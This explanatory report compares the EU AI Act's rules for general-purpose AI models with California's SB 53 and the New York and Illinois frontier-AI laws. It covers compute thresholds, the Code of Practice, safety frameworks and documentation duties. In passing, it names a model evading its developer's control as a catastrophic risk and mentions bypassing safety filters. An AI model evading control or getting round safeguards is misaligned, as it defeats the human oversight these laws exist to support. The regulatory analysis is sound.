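# Documentation, model evaluation and cybersecurity duties for general-purpose AI in the European Union and the United States

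## Which rules apply to general-purpose AI in the EU and the US, and to whom?

A general-purpose AI model is a model that can do many different jobs, such as writing, translating and programming, and that other companies can build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The European Union has imposed legal duties on the developers of such models since August 2025, and a few US states have since done the same. Developers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties. They must document how they manage severe risks, test for those risks and protect the models from theft.

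The EU and individual US states have written similar requirements for general-purpose AI. No joint EU-US instrument contains these duties, so a developer has to comply with each set separately. In the EU, they come from the AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024 that binds companies directly in every member state. In the US, the binding rules are state laws. Congress has passed no equivalent, and federal agencies work through voluntary agreements with developers.

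California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first legislation of its kind in the country. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. The definitions in the 2026 bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, match California's almost word for word. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the three laws as an "emerging de facto national standard".

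### Models, weights and training compute

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many downstream systems or applications. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside *Article 51*, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

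The state laws use a similar concept, the "foundation model", which they define as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Coverage differs mainly because of the numerical thresholds rather than the wording of the definitions.

A model is also different from an AI *system*, which is the finished product someone builds around it, such as a tool for screening job applications. The AI Act has separate rules and a separate timetable for high-risk systems.

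SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the policy archive AGORA) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who copies all of a model's weights has the model without having paid to train it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip and is not used in these thresholds.

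Compute is useful as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. When California officials review SB 53's definitions, they must consider, among other things, whether a definition can be applied early and simply and whether outsiders can verify the result. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a threshold that covered the leading models one year may cover ordinary ones later.

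### The two EU tiers

The AI Act places some duties on every "provider" of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The Act sets no compute threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack in *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* that the indicative criterion is whether a model's training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

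The threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that a model above it stays outside the rules if it does only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, and that a broadly capable model below it can still be covered. The Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 in its draft to 10^23, but the lower tier still includes many models. The Stack cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 in July 2025, with another 126 possibly above it.

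The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the presumption is that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption can fail in both directions:

- A provider above 10^25 can contest it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite its compute.
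- The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks after their model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows well before the run ends that its model will meet the condition, so the two weeks can expire while the model is still in training.

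The EU classification does not depend on revenue. A start-up with no sales that trains a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations is in the same tier as the largest technology companies.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules also apply to companies outside the EU that place models on the Union market. According to the FAQ, "placing on the market" includes offering a model through downloads, cloud access or a programming interface. It also includes keeping a model in-house but using it for processes essential to a service the company sells to others.

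Under the Commission's indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original (law firm Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute and the model is in the systemic-risk tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a business adapts a model to its own documents or tone, uses far less compute.

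### The open-source exemption

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, exempts providers that release a model openly from two of their duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities and supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.

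Providers of exempt open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so the provider of an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties unless it successfully contests the classification.

SB 53's definitions do not distinguish between open releases and paid services. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes including use, modification and copying, which covers both.

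### The state thresholds

The state laws begin where training compute passes 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk figure. A model above that line is a "frontier model", and the company that trained it, or has begun to train it, is a "frontier developer". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, which developers typically apply after the main run.)

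A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The definition does not limit this to revenue from AI, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can qualify through the group's sales. An independent laboratory that has raised billions of dollars does not qualify if its revenue is below the threshold. New York originally defined large developers by compute but adopted California's revenue figure when it amended its law in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

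Frontier developers below $500 million in annual revenue must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

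The state laws have no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify other people's models. They define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. On the most natural reading, this excludes a business that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model, though the way the laws count the original training run makes the wording less clear.

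The state laws also differ in territorial scope. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. DLA Piper notes that California and Illinois set no minimum level of in-state activity. For a model sold online, the practical effect is much the same in all three states.

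### A worked example

A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Roughly two of the six operations run the token through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust each weight afterwards. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those the formula takes the part in use.)

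Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk applies and the provider owes the full set of EU duties. It is also 4% below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois, so the model is not a frontier model in those states and their duties do not apply to it, regardless of its developer's revenue.

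Training on 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would bring the total to just over 10^26 operations. The total would also exceed 10^26 if the developer kept to 40 trillion tokens but spent more than 4 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because the state laws count those too. A developer that counts only its main training run can therefore misjudge whether it exceeds the threshold.

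Training a language model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in the larger example. That is enough to meet the lower EU tier's indicative threshold for general-purpose AI.

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the EU thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Parliament and the governments of the member states can object but need not pass a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can enact them.

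### Which risks count

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" with numbers. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
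- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. Under New York's text, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

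In the EU, the list of risks used in practice comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet the AI Act's duties. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the regimes in a summary it updated in July 2026. The summary lists the Code's four risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It gives the threshold of harm as "significant impact", without specifying a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

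The lists overlap most on weapons and loss of control. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as large-scale deception of the public, which the state definition omits. Both include cyberattacks, but the state laws cover them only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack counts as cyber offence under the Code but appears to fall outside the cyberattack part of the state definition. This gap is substantial because most misuse of today's models is directed by people.

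| Law | Who bears the main duties | Risks covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 FLOP); lighter duties for all other general-purpose models | "Significant impact" through CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence or harmful manipulation, as the Code lists them | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
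| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million; lighter duties below that revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, or loss of control | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; safety framework and independent audit from 1 January 2028 |

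### When the duties begin

The EU duties took effect a year before anyone could enforce them. Article 113 of the AI Act applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delays Article 101, which covers fines for their providers, according to the copy of the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignored its duties in early 2026 was therefore breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

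Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension applies to each model separately, so a company that released one model in May 2025 and its successor in October 2025 has had to comply for the successor since its release.

In the US, only California's law is in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, with Illinois's duties phased in. From that date, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state before it may operate a frontier model there. Illinois's SB 315 does not require the safety framework or the annual independent audit, its most distinctive feature, until 1 January 2028. DLA Piper mentions the 2028 date only for the audit, but METR cites separate provisions of the statute that set it for the audit and for the framework.

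The EU's 2026 delay to the AI Act applies to the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, not to the rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of products already under EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

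The Omnibus did not change the classification rules and duties for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, or their start date of 2 August 2025. In the same chapter, it amended only Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

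## How do these laws turn a broad duty into specific steps?

The EU and the US states both leave most of the detail out of their statutes. The AI Act states a short duty, while a voluntary code, Commission guidelines and eventually technical standards describe how to meet it. California, New York and Illinois instead require each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

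The AI Act's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not list which attackers the provider must keep out or which controls it must install. California's SB 53 also sets no minimum level of security, but it requires the developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights. A company can look up the expected measures for the EU in the Code of Practice, while in California it chooses its own measures, which the state can then enforce.

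### The EU's short duties and long code

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these duties into numbered commitments, each with more specific measures.

Commitment 8 shows how much the Code adds to Article 55, which does not specify who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code divides this responsibility into four parts: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must assign each part and describe the allocation in its safety framework. It must also give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. Even with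 this detail, the Commission saw a need for a separate report on how to interpret the commitment, with a checklist for companies. The report came out 15 months after the Code.

The Commission's guidelines explain who has duties under the Act, and the Code describes how to carry them out. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give the final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that interprets the Act differently may have to defend its interpretation in court.

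### What signing the Code does

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed that it was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Providers can also demonstrate compliance in other ways. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that it specifies "a way of complying", in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

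Signing the Code mainly changes how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Other providers must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

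A company can therefore decline to sign the Code and still have to measure itself against it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, likewise notes that the Commission draws on the Code when assessing alternative approaches.

The legal duty comes from the Act, even for companies that sign the Code. A company that misses one of the Code's measures loses an easy way to prove compliance on that point, but it has broken the law only if it has failed to meet Article 53 or 55. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and companies will then decide whether to sign the new version.

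### Who signed, and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI still has to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but it must show compliance by other means.

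Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

Kaplan's second complaint has some basis in the texts on at least one point. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require an outside evaluator. The Code does require one, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that companies objected that this requirement goes beyond the Act.

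Refusing to sign the Code gives Meta more freedom over its methods, but the Act's duties still apply. Joel Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that the incentive to sign depends on whether the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently. If non-signatories face no extra scrutiny in practice, signing brings little advantage.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

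A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. It has a stronger legal effect than the Code. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the company does not conform.

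Suppose the AI Office doubts that a provider has tested a model properly. If the provider followed a listed standard that covers testing, the AI Office must prove that the testing was inadequate. If the provider followed the Code, this is evidence in its favour, but the law does not presume that it has complied.

No provider of a general-purpose model can use the stronger route yet. By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for such models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated that month. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code first.

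The standards for high-risk AI systems show how long the process can take. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

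Transparency is a concern as well as speed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a November 2026 request for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

### The states' self-written rules

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The topics, which Justine Gluck lists in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures to reduce that risk, and cybersecurity. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and measures.

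A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Many of these companies had already published safety policies voluntarily. The think tank Brookings says SB 53 turns this "patchwork of self-regulation" into a statutory system.

In a hypothetical case, Company A's framework promises to test every three months whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons, while Company B's promises to repeat such tests "when appropriate". Both companies then test once a year. Company A has broken its framework and can face a penalty, but Company B probably has not, even though the public is no safer with its model than with Company A's.

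### Outside standards in state law

One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. Two obvious candidates are the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

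SB 53 does not make either of them mandatory. The developer must describe its approach to outside standards, but can choose which to use and how far to follow them. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Illinois takes the same approach, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

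A voluntary standard can become binding on a company. If a developer commits in its framework to following specific parts of NIST's guide, its duty to comply with the framework covers those parts too. Lawyers therefore have a reason to write that the developer "draws on" the guide rather than "complies with" it.

The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It requested a new European standard for that purpose.

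### How well each method works

A developer that writes its own framework can revise it as soon as it discovers a new risk, without waiting for a legislature or a standards body. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The same freedom lets a developer weaken its promises. SB 53 requires the developer to explain a material change to its framework publicly, but not to get official approval. The law therefore relies heavily on customers, employees, journalists and researchers to notice a weaker commitment and object. They can do that only if the framework is specific enough to compare with the previous version.

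Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is more critical. It rates SB 53 against ten principles, gives it none of the top scores, and concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The ratings partly reflect the choice of principles, which include explainability and the handling of training data, neither of which SB 53 was meant to regulate. The conclusion is fair for a framework that commits the developer to very little, but it understates the duty to comply, since a developer that breaks a specific commitment can face a penalty.

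The Code gives companies less room than state law does to choose their own level of ambition, because every signatory accepts the same commitments. Signatories still write their own safety frameworks, as companies do under state law, but the Code specifies in much more detail what the frameworks must cover.

How uniformly companies apply these rules also depends on how they interpret flexible words. Article 55 requires evaluation tools that reflect "the state of the art", and Commitment 8 requires "appropriate" resources. Such terms keep the rules from becoming outdated as testing improves, but two companies can interpret them differently in good faith. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

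The EU method is better at letting someone other than the company decide what is adequate. The AI Office can reject a provider's reading of "appropriate", and a court can settle the dispute. In California, an official can object that a company's framework omits a required topic or that the company has broken it, but SB 53 does not appear to let the official demand a more ambitious framework.

### Why the results look alike

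The three state laws are similar because New York's legislators copied from California's law, and Illinois's legislators copied substantially from both, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The similarity between the state laws and the EU's rules is harder to explain.

All three shared duties have a precedent in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government their training activities, safety test results and measures for protecting model weights. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the state laws use the same threshold.

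Companies were developing similar rules for themselves. In September 2023, a month before Biden's order, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories (20, by CSIS's count) promised to publish safety frameworks, assess their models for severe risks and protect unreleased weights.

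The "Brussels effect", law professor Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, may explain why the EU and US rules are similar. This is plausible because the AI Act had been in force for more than a year, and the Code had been public for almost three months, when Newsom signed SB 53.

CSIS thinks this is probably not the main explanation. It argues that the regimes developed in parallel, through many of the same people:

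- Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. Soon after Newsom vetoed it, Bengio began chairing the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation.
- Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto.
- Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave their views to regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, as did many of the same civil society groups.

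This overlap shows how ideas could have passed between California and Brussels, but not in which direction, since Bengio could have carried them either way just as easily.

California's legislators could not have taken the idea of a written safety and security protocol from the Code. SB 1047 already required one when Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the first draft of the Code did not appear until that November. Article 55 does not mention such a document. The legislators could have taken the idea from company policies or the Seoul commitments, which were also available to the Code's drafters. CSIS also cites University of Oxford research that found a great deal of alignment between companies' published frameworks and the Code's safety measures.

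CSIS has an interest in this conclusion because it wants a federal administration that is hostile to regulation to build on the state laws, and it urges the government not to regard them as European imports. It accepts that EU policy may have had some influence. But the chronology of safety frameworks and the compute threshold supports CSIS's account over the idea that the EU exported its rules.

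### What SB 1047's veto removed

EU and US rules also converged because legislators left most of SB 1047's strictest provisions out of later laws. The bill went well beyond the AI Act, and experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome at the time.

| Provision in SB 1047 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down fully (the "kill switch") | California, New York and Illinois all left it out |
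| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 53 omits it; New York legislators passed a similar ban in 2025 but later removed it |
| Mandatory outside audits | SB 53 requires only disclosure about the use of outside assessors; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | None of the three state laws includes them |
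| A dedicated regulatory board | SB 53 does not create one |

Newsom stated a different objection in his veto message. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 does little to address this, since it keeps a compute threshold and reserves most duties for large frontier developers. Legislators also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk.

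CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After the state enacted a version that industry would tolerate, New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it.

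## What must a developer document, and who may read it?

A large developer that has signed the Code of Practice and offers the same frontier model in Europe and California must prepare eight documents or sets of documents. The EU documents are far more detailed, but most go only to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. The Californian ones can be short, and anyone can read two of the three.

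| Document | Who must write it | When it is due | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Every general-purpose provider, except for exempt open models | By market release | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU information for builders | As above | By market release | Companies that build on the model |
| EU summary of training content | Every general-purpose provider, open models included | By market release | The public |
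| EU safety framework | Code signatories with a systemic-risk model | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU model report | As above | By market release | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| State safety framework | Large frontier developers | In force in California; New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | The public |
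| State transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| State internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A state office, in confidence |

### Technical documentation for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The provider must hand this over only if the AI Office or a national authority requests it, so the provider of a modest model may never have to show it to an official.

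The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The general part covers:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of AI system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the types and formats of input and output.

The detailed part of the documentation covers the design of the model and its training, with the reasons for the main choices, and the computing resources, training time and energy consumption. It also covers the training, testing and validation data. The provider must describe where this data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

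Companies that build on the model receive a different set of information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The list omits training methods, compute and energy use, but adds practical details such as how the model interacts with outside software and how much text it can take in at once. A business that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for screening job applications has its own duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them without knowing the model's capabilities and limits.

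### Which reader sees which field

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) combines the two annexes in a single *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories can use another format if it contains the same information. The form marks each field for one or more of three readers, and gives the most sensitive numbers to different readers at different levels of precision.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
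|---|---|---|---|
| General architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Maximum input and output size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
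| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | No |
| Compute for a benchmark task after training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The recommended lengths for the form's entries total about 3,000 words, including 20 for the architecture and 400 for the training process. A provider that cannot estimate its energy use because a chip or cloud supplier withholds the data may enter "N/A", but should state what information is missing.

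The model in the earlier worked example had 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion training tokens and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The AI Office could obtain all three figures. A company building on the model would learn only that it has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. This is less than Annex XII suggests, since the annex lists the "number of parameters" among the things such a company should receive.

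A company that plans to modify the model heavily needs the missing compute figure to tell whether the one-third rule would make it a provider itself. It can ask the developer for the figure. A developer that has signed the Code must supply further information that a builder needs to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the company has to estimate the figure or use the Commission's fallback threshold.

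A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model must document only its modification. All signatories must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only document that every provider of general-purpose AI must publish in the EU. The European Commission supplies a template with an explanatory notice. The provider is to list the main data collections used to train the model, such as large public or private databases, and describe its other sources in a narrative. The notice links the summary to the interests of holders of copyright and other intellectual property rights.

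The template also defines the broad categories of data source that the *Model Documentation Form* uses: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. A newspaper publisher could learn from a summary that a named news archive was in the training data, but could not expect a list of the articles.

### The EU safety framework

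The second section of Annex XI requires providers of systemic-risk models to add a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the architecture of the system around the model. These requirements apply whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

Signatories also write a safety framework, which describes the company's general methods, and a model report, which applies those methods to one model. Commitment 1 of the Code of Practice governs the framework. The framework centers on "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier higher than any the model has reached.

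In a hypothetical framework, the first tier for biological weapons might cover models that can explain published laboratory methods, and the second might cover models that can correct a novice's mistakes well enough for the novice to finish the work. The company would describe in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier. It would also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. State law does not require a comparable forecast.

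The framework also covers:

- the points in development at which the company runs quick additional tests;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to proceed;
- who inside the company is responsible for what;
- how the company updates the framework.

The AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days of the company's final approval. The company must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it is failing. In each assessment, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year, and record any time it did not follow the framework and why. Each update to the framework comes with a changelog.

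### The model report and the argument for release

Commitment 7 governs the model report. The heart of it is a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks from the model are acceptable. A company reaches that conclusion in several steps:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".
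3. It compares the model with the tiers in its framework and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may proceed only once the answer is yes.

The Code requires each signatory to choose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally capable models. The report must therefore contain enough detail for the AI Office to judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company's justification depends on its filters blocking dangerous biology questions and someone publishes a reliable way around them, the company has to update the report.

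The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the company from choosing only flattering examples. Five is a small number for a test with thousands of questions, but the AI Office can ask for more.

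The report also describes the model's intended behaviour, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user input). It describes all the safety and security measures, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly provide an interim version with the justification and any major changes in the risk landscape. A company can therefore release a model before the AI Office has seen the full test results.

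Later changes can also require the company to update its report. If it deliberately alters the model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

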